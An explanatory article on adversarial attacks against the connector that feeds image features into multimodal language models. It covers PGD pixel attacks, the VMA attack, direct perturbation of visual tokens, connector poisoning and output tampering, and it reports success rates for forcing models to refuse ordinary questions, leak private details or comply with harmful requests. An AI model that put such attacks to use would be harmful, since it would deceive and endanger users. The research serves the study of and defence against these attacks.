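# Adversarial attacks on the vision-language connector of multimodal language models

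## What is the connector in a multimodal language model?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. Most of these models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The connector, a comparatively small network, converts these into vectors called visual tokens, which the language model can process in the same way as words. The language model then writes the reply. Papers also call the connector a projector, an adapter or a merger.

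An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, internal values or weights that makes the model misbehave. Researchers use "connector attack" for three such changes. In direct feature perturbation, the attacker alters the visual tokens after the connector produces them. In a connector-targeted image attack, the attacker changes only the image's pixels, choosing the change for its effect on the connector's output. In connector poisoning, the attacker alters the connector's weights before deployment so that chosen inputs later trigger chosen behaviour. Each attack requires different access, so success at one is weak evidence about the other two.

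### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that attack papers often test, has about the simplest connector in use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. They built it largely from existing parts: CLIP's vision encoder and the language model Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. The sizes below are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

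The input is an image of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each. The encoder cuts it into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, with 24 patches along each side. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and at the end each patch has a vector of 1,024 numbers. Because the layers mix information between patches, the vector for a patch of sky also contains some information about the beach below it.

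The connector then takes these vectors one at a time. It is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, which means a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function called GELU, and another matrix multiplication. For one patch vector $v$ the visual token $z$ is

$$z = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ has 4,096 × 1,024 entries and $W_2$ has 4,096 × 4,096, so with the two bias vectors the connector has 20,979,712 parameters. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, round this to 21 million and put it far below 1% of the language model's parameters. The connector's size depends heavily on the language model's width. With the narrower LLaMA-3.2-1B, the two-layer MLP in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) has only 6.3 million parameters.

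| Stage | Array | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 336 × 336 × 3 | 338,688 |
| Patches | 576 × 588 | 338,688 |
| Encoder output | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Visual tokens | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |

The array grows sevenfold from the first row to the last, but the connector adds no information about the picture. The 2.4 million numbers in the last row are a fixed function of 338,688 pixel values, so most arrays of that size don't correspond to any image.

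What remains is to hand the visual tokens to the language model. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector by looking it up in an embedding table, and for Vicuna-7B that vector also has 4,096 numbers. The visual tokens simply join the same sequence. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which trains MLP connectors for frozen language models as large as GLM-5.2, sets out this kind of pipeline in a few symbols: with encoder $E$, connector $P$, language model $f$, image $x$ and question $q$,

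$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad y = f([Z\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)]),$$

where the semicolon means "placed one after the other". One difference from text matters for security. A word's vector must come from the finite embedding table, whereas a visual token can take any value, so an attacker can adjust it by arbitrarily small amounts.

LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained only the connector, on 558,000 image–text pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together, on 665,000 examples of instructions with images. The original LLaVA used a single matrix as its connector. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the two-layer MLP and held the rest constant, the score on MME, a perception benchmark, rose from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 46.8% to 47.3%. These modest gains suggest that a single matrix works nearly as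 well as the MLP.

### The Q-Former and connectors inside the language model

An MLP connector translates every image patch. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer), which instead extracts a fixed number of vectors from the whole image. It has 32 learned queries, each a vector of 768 numbers. The queries are fixed after training, so the Q-Former starts with the same 32 vectors for every image.

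The queries collect information by cross-attention. The network computes from each patch vector a key $k_j$, which serves for comparison, and a value $v_j$, which carries content. Query $q_i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. A patch whose key points in the same direction as the query gets a large weight $a_{ij}$, and the weights for one query sum to 1. Every query can therefore draw on any part of the picture. The Q-Former applies this cross-attention in every second block, and the queries also exchange information with each other through self-attention.

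In BLIP-2 with the CLIP encoder, the Q-Former receives a 224-pixel image as 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (256 patches and one summary vector) and outputs 32 vectors of 768, reducing 263,168 numbers to 24,576. A final matrix then converts the 32 vectors to the width of the language model. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's connector, although it passes on far fewer tokens.

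Li and colleagues trained it in two stages. Stage one involves no large language model. The Q-Former sits on top of a frozen encoder (one whose weights do not change) and learns from image–text pairs through three objectives:

- A contrastive objective compares the 32 query outputs with a caption's vector, keeps the best match, and pushes that similarity up for the right caption and down for the captions of other images.
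- A generation objective makes the network write the caption. The text part cannot see the image directly, so whatever it needs has to pass through the queries.
- A matching objective trains a classifier to tell whether an image and a text belong together.

In stage two, the developers attached a frozen language model and trained the Q-Former on that model's errors in predicting text. Stage one took 250,000 training steps and stage two 80,000. After stage one, the Q-Former already relates images to language but has not yet been trained with any particular language model, so Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) base their attack on that version in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, also feeds the user's question into the Q-Former, so the same photograph can yield different visual tokens for different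 questions.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, call the Q-Former a compressed connector and the MLP an uncompressed one, and find compressed connectors easier to attack through the image. They define a compressed connector as one that outputs a small, fixed number of tokens however many the encoder supplies. An uncompressed connector outputs tokens in proportion to the encoder's, which may mean the same number, half or a quarter. An MLP that merges four patches into one token therefore still counts as uncompressed.

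DeepMind took another approach with Flamingo, published in 2022. It inserted new cross-attention layers into the language model itself, so that the model can use image features at several depths as it generates text. A resampler, a module that works much like the Q-Former's queries, first reduces the image to a fixed number of vectors. This design has far more trainable parameters, 10.2 billion in the largest Flamingo by Li and colleagues' count. It also has no self-contained connector that a developer could download from a stranger and plug in, so Wang and colleagues exclude it from their study of poisoned connectors.

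### Designs in current models

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two dominant connector designs, query-based resamplers and MLPs that merge neighbouring patches. Fang and colleagues compared them using the same encoder, language model, training recipe and number of output tokens, and the MLP scored higher in every setting. With 8 million training samples and the token count cut to a quarter, the MLP averaged 71.7 over eight benchmarks and the resampler 64.8. With 16 million samples and the count cut to a sixteenth, the gap almost closed, to 70.8 against 70.4. They attribute the MLP's advantage to the fact that it keeps neighbouring patches together, while the resampler has to learn the spatial layout.

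Most recent open models use an MLP as the connector. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025) use a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token. The smallest version cuts images into 16 × 16-pixel patches, so one token covers 32 × 32 pixels and a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. *Penguin-VL* (2026) has the same three-part structure, but its developers built the encoder from a small language model.

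LLaVA-1.5 and the Q-Former models have just one route from the connector to the language model, but Qwen3-VL has several. Besides its main connector, it has extra ones that take features from three different depths of the encoder and add their output to the language model's internal values in its first three layers. This method is called DeepStack, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite vision models use a variant of it. In a model like this, "the connector's output" is several arrays that enter at different points, so an attacker who overwrites only the visual tokens at the input leaves the other routes intact.

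Some models have no vision encoder, and so no connector in the strict sense. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and uses a single matrix to turn each patch's 6,912 raw numbers into a language-model input of 3,840 numbers. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, does this with a four-layer MLP on patches of 40 × 40 pixels. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that in the first 12 of Gemma's 48 layers, the internal representation of an image hardly changed when they swapped its caption. The early layers seem to act as the encoder, so the boundary that a connector would mark has moved inside the language model.

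Encoder-free models remain a minority. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without an encoder and found the encoder-free ones less efficient on images throughout the range they measured. Extrapolating their fitted curves suggests that encoder-free models catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses, but need much more training to catch up on tasks such as reading text in images. Models labelled "natively multimodal" can still have an encoder and a connector, even if they were trained on images and text together. Outsiders usually cannot check which design a closed commercial model has.

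### How attackers compute a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to produce a large change in what the model does with it. The calculation needs a loss, a single number that measures how well the attack is going. For a connector-targeted image attack, Zhang and colleagues use the mean squared difference between the visual tokens of the clean image, $P$, and those of the altered image, $P'$:

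$$L = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(P_{ij}-P'_{ij}\right)^2,$$

with $I$ tokens of $J$ numbers each (576 and 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5). The larger $L$ is, the further the visual tokens have moved.

The gradient of the loss has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises slightly. Software computes it by the same procedure that developers use to train the weights on fixed data, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

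A perturbation budget keeps the attacker's change small. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Other budgets limit the total size of the change or the number of elements the attacker may alter, for example 10% of the visual tokens.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts these pieces together. Starting near the clean image $x$, the attacker repeats

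$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla L(x^{(t)})\right)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero entry moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. If a value is then more than $\epsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Zhang and colleagues take 20 steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$.

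In a toy example, the image has two pixel values, 100 and 200, and the connector outputs the single number $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. For the clean image $z$ is −100, and the loss is $(z+100)^2$. The budget is 8 and the step is 5. The loss and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, which gives the attacker no direction, so the attack first adds a little random noise. This might produce, for example, the image (101, 199), where $z$ is −95 and the loss is 25.

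1. The gradient is $2 \times 5 \times (3, -2) = (30, -20)$. Its signs are plus and minus, so the values move to (106, 194). Both lie within 8 of the original. Now $z$ is −70 and the loss is 900.
2. The gradient is $2 \times 30 \times (3, -2) = (180, -120)$, with the same signs, and the step leads to (111, 189). Both values are now 11 away from the original, so the projection pulls them back to (108, 192). There $z$ is −60 and the loss is 1,600.

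The output changed by 40 even though neither pixel changed by more than 8. If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, a linear output with weights $w_k$ can shift by at most $\epsilon\sum_k |w_k|$. This sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, and a real image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values that can each contribute a little. Real encoders and connectors are not linear, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

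### Goals, knowledge and transfer

The example was an untargeted attack, in which the attacker wants the output to change and does not care how. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular result. If a model is asked about the colour of a pedestrian's coat, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model names the colour the attacker chose. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the untargeted problem as maximising the loss relative to the true answer, and the targeted one as minimising the loss relative to the chosen answer. For a targeted attack, the plus sign in front of $\alpha$ in PGD therefore becomes a minus. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker intended, so rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable.

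An attacker needs the weights to compute a gradient. Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the target model's structure and all its weights. A black-box attacker knows neither and can only send inputs and see replies. Grey-box covers everything in between, and its definition varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the encoder's weights and knows the connector's type, but doesn't have the connector's weights or any information about the language model. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mixed several levels. The grey-box setting has had the least attention, although it suits models that developers assemble from public parts.

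An attacker without the target's weights can use PGD on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and then submit the resulting image to the target. If the image works there too, the attack transfers. The attacker could instead send the target many queries and infer from the replies which changes help. Cao and colleagues rule this out for their own work as too resource-intensive in practice. Transfer has worked against commercial systems. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which images optimised against surrogate vision encoders made Google's Bard describe them wrongly.

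Zhang and colleagues obtain surrogate connectors in two ways. If the target has a sibling model, they use the sibling's connector. For example, they attack an InstructBLIP built on one language model using the Q-Former from an InstructBLIP built on another. If there is no sibling, they train a connector of the right type from scratch on the public encoder. Both methods rely on the attacker having the same encoder as the target. Attackers can get the encoder used in LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, because the developers left the public encoder unchanged. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, then all three parts together, so its encoder no longer matches the public checkpoint it started from. Attackers can still use Qwen3-VL's encoder because the model's own weights are public. For a closed model trained the same way, they would have only an approximation of the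 encoder.

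## How does changing connector features differ from changing the image or the output?

Attacks on multimodal models can be classified by what the attacker changes and where the attacker measures the loss. The attacker may change the image's pixels, the visual tokens, the connector's weights or the reply. The loss may depend on the encoder's output, the connector's output or the words the model generates. Researchers often use a single label, such as "feature attack", to describe both what is changed and where the loss is measured.

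| The attacker changes | Loss on encoder output | Loss on connector output | Loss on generated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Encoder-targeted image attack | Connector-targeted image attack | End-to-end image attack |
| Visual tokens | Impossible | Direct feature perturbation | Direct feature perturbation |
| Connector weights | Impossible | Connector poisoning | Connector poisoning |
| Token probabilities or reply | Impossible | Impossible | Output tampering |

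Some combinations of attack point and loss are impossible because a change affects only what the model computes afterwards. The encoder has already finished when an attacker overwrites the visual tokens, so no choice of new tokens can change a loss computed on the encoder's output.

Some attacks need no loss or optimisation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, study an attacker who intercepts visual tokens on their way from a user's device to a server. One of their methods picks tokens at random and reverses the sign of every number in them. A refined version uses a loss to choose the tokens. The loss estimates how much altering each token would disturb a simplified self-attention, $\mathrm{softmax}(VV^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, which the attacker can compute from the visual tokens $V$ without any model's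 weights. This version belongs in the table's connector-output column.

### Ambiguous names

"Output attack" can mean an end-to-end image attack or output tampering. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, use "output-level attacks" for methods that change pixels to increase the model's error or its uncertainty about the next word. These are end-to-end image attacks, which don't alter the software that serves the model. Output tampering requires control of that software and doesn't change the image.

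"Feature attack" is just as unclear, since it can mean changing the embeddings directly or changing them through the input. Jain and colleagues describe feature-space attacks as ones that "aim to directly perturb these joint embeddings", but the attackers they describe craft inputs, which change the embeddings only indirectly. Their survey sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which doesn't require separating the two cases.

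*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-space attacks from representation-space attacks. If $\phi$ is the part of a network that computes an internal representation, a data-space attack produces $\phi(x+\delta)$ and a representation-space attack produces $\phi(x)+\delta$. For vision-language models, however, the paper counts adversarial images as representation-space attacks, because it treats text as the model's data and an image as a disturbance of its internal activations. The table above lists the same attack as a change of pixels.

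### An end-to-end image attack: VMA

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, present the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA). The attacker picks an exact reply and looks for a barely altered image that makes the model produce it. For a question $q$ and a target reply with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_l$, VMA searches for the image $x'$ that maximises

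$$\prod_{i=1}^{l} p(t_i \mid q, x', t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The attack is white-box. Its gradient runs from the word probabilities back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels.

Ordinary PGD failed at this task when they tried it on LLaVA. They give two reasons: each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, which makes the objective harder than an image classifier's, and PGD's projection step makes the gradient discontinuous. VMA therefore uses Adam, an optimiser that smooths its steps with running averages of past gradients, and replaces the projection with a change of variables. It gives each pixel value an unrestricted number $z$ and computes

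$$x' = \underline{x} + \sigma(z)\,(\overline{x}-\underline{x}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z},$$

where $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows. With a budget of 8 steps, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. Setting $z=0$ gives 100, $z=2$ gives about 106, and no value of $z$ gives more than 108. The optimiser can move $z$ freely without ever breaking the budget.

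The main test combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target texts into 500 cases for each of four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. GPT-4o judged whether each reply met the criterion. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and prompts and averaged 90.75%, although the paper's text gives 90.25%. Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL have identical rates on four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error.

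Further tests applied VMA to particular harms. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Behaviour the attacker wants | Success with unaltered images | Success at $\epsilon = 4/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that a visible object is present | 0.3–6.7% | 99.0–100% |
| Refuse an ordinary question | 0–0.6% | 88.2–96.9% |
| Disclose private details | 0% | 70.8–99.1% |
| Comply with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.6–42.8% | 88.1–99.8% |
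| Write a caption when asked to classify | 24.1–81.4% | 85.5–97.6% |

The middle column is the baseline for the last. LLaVA already complied with 42.8% of the harmful requests when the image was unaltered, and Phi3 met the captioning criterion 81.4% of the time because a classification and a caption often overlap. The first row shows the attack's effect most clearly, since the models almost never denied the object's presence without an attack.

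Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VMA images transfer poorly between model architectures and that it is harder to force a model to output longer target texts. The numbers therefore apply to an attacker who has all of the target model's weights.

VMA has to compute its loss on the generated words because the attacker wants the model to produce specific ones. For an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, a loss on internal features can work better. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared seven white-box image attacks that used the same pixel budgets and 1,000 optimisation steps but different losses. Their own loss pushes the altered image's internal vectors away from the clean image's, in both the encoder and the language model. It also pushes vectors towards directions that the next matrix multiplication shrinks almost to zero.

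They ran each attack on 100 images and measured how far the model's description drifted from the original one. On Qwen2.5-VL, their loss lowered a word-overlap score by a further 30.5% to 97.9% relative to the strongest competitor. The competitors included two losses on the output. The gain was at most 18.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.1% on Gemma-3. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because they chose the layers for their loss by attack performance on a small validation set.

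### What reaches the language model

Let $\varphi$ be the encoder and $P$ the connector, so that $V = P(\varphi(x))$ is the array of visual tokens for a clean image $x$ (called $Z$ in the earlier pipeline formula). The attacks differ in which arrays they can substitute for $V$.

| Attack | The language model receives | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any image attack | $P(\varphi(x+\delta))$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ |
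| Direct feature perturbation | $V+\Delta$ | Same array shape, often a cap on the number of altered tokens |
| Connector poisoning | $P'(\varphi(x))$ | The altered connector $P'$ must work normally on ordinary inputs |
| Output tampering | $V$ | The altered reply must look plausible |

Every image attack produces a feature change $\Delta = P(\varphi(x+\delta)) - P(\varphi(x))$, but for most choices of $\Delta$, no image has the visual tokens $V+\Delta$. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, where the image reaches the language model only through the visual tokens, an attacker who can write any tokens can therefore do everything an image attacker can, and more. This holds only when there are no limits on the size of the changes. A limit of eight brightness steps per pixel and a limit of 10% of visual tokens have no common unit, so neither can be called tighter.

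### The dimension count for LLaVA-1.5

A toy connector shows why most feature changes give features that no image can produce. Suppose an image is a single number $x$ and the connector maps it to the features $(x, x^2)$. These pairs form a parabola. The image 2 gives (2, 4), and an attacker who adds 1 to the second feature gets (2, 5), which no image can produce. The parabola has zero area, so the same is true of almost every point in the plane.

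LLaVA-1.5 converts an image's 338,688 pixel values into 589,824 encoder outputs, which its connector converts into 2,359,296 numbers. The connector outputs that images can produce therefore form a set of at most 338,688 dimensions in a 2,359,296-dimensional space. This set has zero volume, just as a parabola has zero area in the plane.

Having fewer inputs than outputs doesn't by itself prove that a function's outputs have zero volume. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) point out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that some continuous curves, called Peano curves, fill a whole square. They prove that a neural network cannot do this if it consists of matrix multiplications, added constants, and rectifiers or smooth increasing functions applied to one number at a time. Their lemma doesn't quite cover LLaVA-1.5, because GELU falls slightly before it rises and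 the encoder's attention layers combine many numbers at once.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) notes that a locally Lipschitz function cannot raise dimension. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near any given input, its output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. GELU and attention are both locally Lipschitz.

The reason is a matter of counting boxes. Write $n$ for the number of inputs and $m$ for the number of outputs, and divide the space of images into $N^n$ small cubes of side $1/N$. Each cube's outputs fit into a box whose side is at most some constant divided by $N$, and the box's volume is then at most a constant divided by $N^m$. All the boxes together have a volume of at most

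$$C\,N^{\,n}\cdot N^{-m} = C\,N^{\,338{,}688-2{,}359{,}296} = C\,N^{-2{,}020{,}608},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $N$. Finer cubes make this as small as one likes, so the true volume is zero.

The same conclusion holds in a computer's finite-precision arithmetic. An image with 8 bits per pixel value takes 2,709,504 bits. If the model stores each visual-token number in 16 bits, the array takes 37,748,736 bits. There are therefore far fewer possible images than possible arrays, and fewer than one array in $2^{34{,}000{,}000}$ comes from any image.

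Even though the reachable arrays have zero volume, they could still come arbitrarily close to every possible array, as the fractions do to every number on the number line. An image attacker could then imitate any feature change almost perfectly. For small changes, the number of dimensions rules this out. Near a given image, the encoder and connector are approximately linear, so pixel changes can move the visual tokens in at most 338,688 independent directions, 14.4% of the total. On average, a random $\Delta$ has at most 14.4% of its squared length in those directions, and small pixel changes cannot reproduce the rest. An optimised $\Delta$ is not random, so its reachable share could be larger.

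LLaVA-1.5's connector also limits the values a single token can take. It computes each 4,096-number token from one 1,024-number vector, so the tokens it can output form a set of at most 1,024 dimensions. An attacker who overwrites a token with arbitrary numbers will almost certainly produce one that the connector could not output for any encoder vector, let alone any image.

The reachable share of directions varies between models. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a LLaVA-1.5 with a wider language model, whose connector outputs 576 × 5,120 numbers, and the share there falls to 11.5%. A quick test for any model is to compare the number of pixel values per visual token with the length of the token. If the token is longer, most feature changes correspond to no image. LLaVA-1.5 has 588 pixel values per token and a token length of 4,096. InternVL3.5-14B has 2,352 pixel values per token, since it turns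 a 448 × 448 image into 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL's main connector has 3,072, at 32 × 32 pixels per token.

### The dimension count for the Q-Former

The comparison is reversed for the Q-Former, which outputs fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. In the BLIP-2 set-up of Li and colleagues, an image has 150,528 pixel values and the Q-Former outputs 24,576 numbers. Since there are about six times as many pixel values as outputs, the counts don't rule out the possibility that every small feature change could be produced by some image.

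Even if an image has more pixel values than the connector has output values, there may be no image that produces the features an attacker wants. For example, a connector that ignored its input would output the same array for every image. The trained Q-Former is designed to discard a lot of visual detail, and we can't tell from the number of dimensions which feature changes are still possible. The pixel budget narrows the options further because the attacker's image must stay within a few brightness steps of the original.

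Whether an image could produce the edited features also depends on whether the attacker edits them before or after the final matrix, which widens the Q-Former's vectors to fit the language model. For a model as wide as Vicuna-7B, the matrix outputs 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. That is still fewer than the number of pixel values, but the matrix computes them from only 24,576 numbers, so its possible outputs span at most 18.75% of the dimensions. An arbitrary edit after the matrix therefore almost certainly matches no image, whereas an edit before it may match one.

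### Limits that apply only to images

Image attacks limit pixel changes mainly so that people who see the altered picture will take it for the original. For visual tokens, which nobody looks at, Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead require the altered array to keep its shape, because a wrong shape would make inference fail and raise an alarm. They also let the attacker change only a fraction of the tokens, usually 10%, on the assumption that more changes are easier to detect, but they don't limit how much each chosen token can change.

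Image files impose a second limit, because they normally store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used budgets of 0.002 to 0.005. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these budgets equal 0.5 to 1.3 brightness steps. Saving such an image as an ordinary file would erase every change smaller than half a step and round larger changes to a whole step. VMA's smallest budget is four steps, so rounding affects it less. Visual tokens don't pass through an image file. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so a perturbation applied directly to the tokens keeps nearly all of its precision.

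The required weights differ too. To find out how pixels affect a loss on the generated words, the attacker needs the chain

$$\nabla_x L = J_\varphi^\top\, J_P^\top\, \nabla_V L,$$

where $J_\varphi$ and $J_P$ are the matrices of partial derivatives of the encoder and the connector. A direct perturbation needs only the last factor, $\nabla_V L$, which comes from the language model. The attacker can skip the backward pass through the encoder and doesn't need the encoder's or the connector's weights. A connector-targeted image attack has the opposite requirements, the weights of the encoder and the connector but not those of the language model. VMA needs all three. Reversing the signs of tokens needs none, only the ability to intercept and replace them.

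Direct perturbation of connector features has no agreed measure of a "small" change. For example, a token with two numbers, (3, 4), has length 5. Doubling it to (6, 8) moves it by 5, and reversing its sign moves it by 10. If the next step rescales every vector to a standard length, as normalisation layers in language models do, the doubling disappears but the reversal remains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count altered tokens, which treats the two changes as equal.

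Their random-noise attack shows how much these measures can differ. They multiply standard Gaussian noise by the token's length, intending to keep the change in proportion to the token. But a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so for $d = 4{,}096$ the noise is about 64 times as long as the token. Reversing a token's sign moves it by only twice its length, yet this did more damage in most of their tests. A natural reference would be the distance that visual tokens move under a standard pixel attack, but that distance depends on the model and the image.

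Direct perturbation also has a drawback, because a fixed $\Delta$ is tied to one model's internal coordinates. Gupta and colleagues prove this for a simple case. One network computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second computes the same function from the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, with output weights $Q^\top w$. Altering the input affects both networks equally, but adding $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's shift has an average size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the first's, or 1.2% for $H = 4{,}096$. That shift is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

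Ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point showed a similar pattern. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on classifiers the attacker had not used, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on those classifiers.

The proof covers adding a fixed vector, but not rules such as sign reversal. Reversing the sign of the second network's representation gives $-Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, which has the same effect on the output as doing the same to the first network's. An attacker can apply such a rule to any model without knowing the model's coordinates.

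### Output tampering

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step, it uses the visual tokens, the question and the reply so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one. Output tampering changes these probabilities, the rule for picking a token or the finished text. It changes the reply the user receives without changing the visual tokens.

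Suppose a model processes an image of a pedestrian in a red coat and gives "red" a probability of 90%, "blue" 5% and all other words together 5%. Software computes these probabilities from scores, and adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its probability relative to the other words by $e^5$, about 148. An attacker who does this to "blue" raises its probability to 89%. The visual tokens still represent a red coat, but later words may shift to fit "blue" because the model uses its earlier words to predict the next ones.

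Rerunning the same image through an untampered copy of the model helps to distinguish the attacks. An adversarial image produces the wrong answer again because the attack is in the file. If the attacker instead changed the output or perturbed the features directly, the copy gives the correct answer, and telling those two attacks apart requires a record of the visual tokens from the original run.

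## Who could reach the connector's features in a deployed system?

A user of a hosted model uploads an image and a question and gets text back. The encoder, connector and language model all run on the provider's servers, so the user has no access to the visual tokens and can attack only through the image. People who run an open model on their own computer can feed it any visual tokens they like, but this affects only their own results.

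Direct feature perturbation becomes a threat in other deployments. Some systems compute visual tokens on a phone or camera and send them to a server. Some serving software accepts precomputed tokens as input, and some data centres run the encoder and the language model on separate machines. Someone who controls the server can also change the tokens, along with nearly everything else on it.

### Tokens sent from a device to the cloud

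Cloud-edge inference splits a model between a device and a server. In the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues attack, the device runs the encoder and the connector, and the server runs the language model. Each request contains the visual tokens and the text prompt, in which placeholders mark where the tokens belong. An attacker who can read the request sees both the tokens and the user's question.

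These requests are large. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B turns an average image into 1,225 visual tokens, which take up 4.8 MB. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report transfer times of 6.1 seconds over 4G and 1.7 seconds over 5G. Each token in this model covers 28 × 28 pixels, so the uncompressed image takes about 2.9 MB, and a JPEG file would be far smaller. If the client sends every token instead of the image, the server doesn't have to encode the image, but the request uses more bandwidth.

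Several research systems try to reduce the amount of data the device sends. In *LAST* (2026), the device sends only a fixed number of visual tokens, chosen for their relevance to the user's question. The paper also describes Progressive Semantic Communication, which compresses the tokens into a form that the sender can refine step by step as the network allows. An older framework, Digital Retina, extracted compact features on the device for cloud models that each did one predefined task.

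Other cloud-edge designs send something other than visual tokens. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of efficient multimodal systems, includes devices that filter out redundant video frames and upload the rest. In *CoVSpec* (2026), a small vision-language model on the phone proposes the next few words, and the phone sends these with their scores to a larger model for checking. An attacker who altered those messages would change the proposed words or their scores rather than visual tokens.

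There is little evidence that real products send visual tokens from users' devices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that practical cloud-edge deployments are increasing, but they cite a workshop paper and a preprint that propose such systems. *LAST* and *CoVSpec* are also research systems. Such a product may still exist, since companies rarely publish how their apps divide the work between device and cloud.

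Attacks on the values passed between parts of a network predate those on visual tokens. In split learning, several parties train one network, each holding some of its layers and passing intermediate results to the others. Fan, Chen and colleagues examined how robust split learning is to adversarial attacks in 2023. In 2025, Luo, Yu and Xiao studied a privacy attack that infers a user's prompt from the intermediate results of a language model running on several machines. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite both as precedents for their work on visual tokens.

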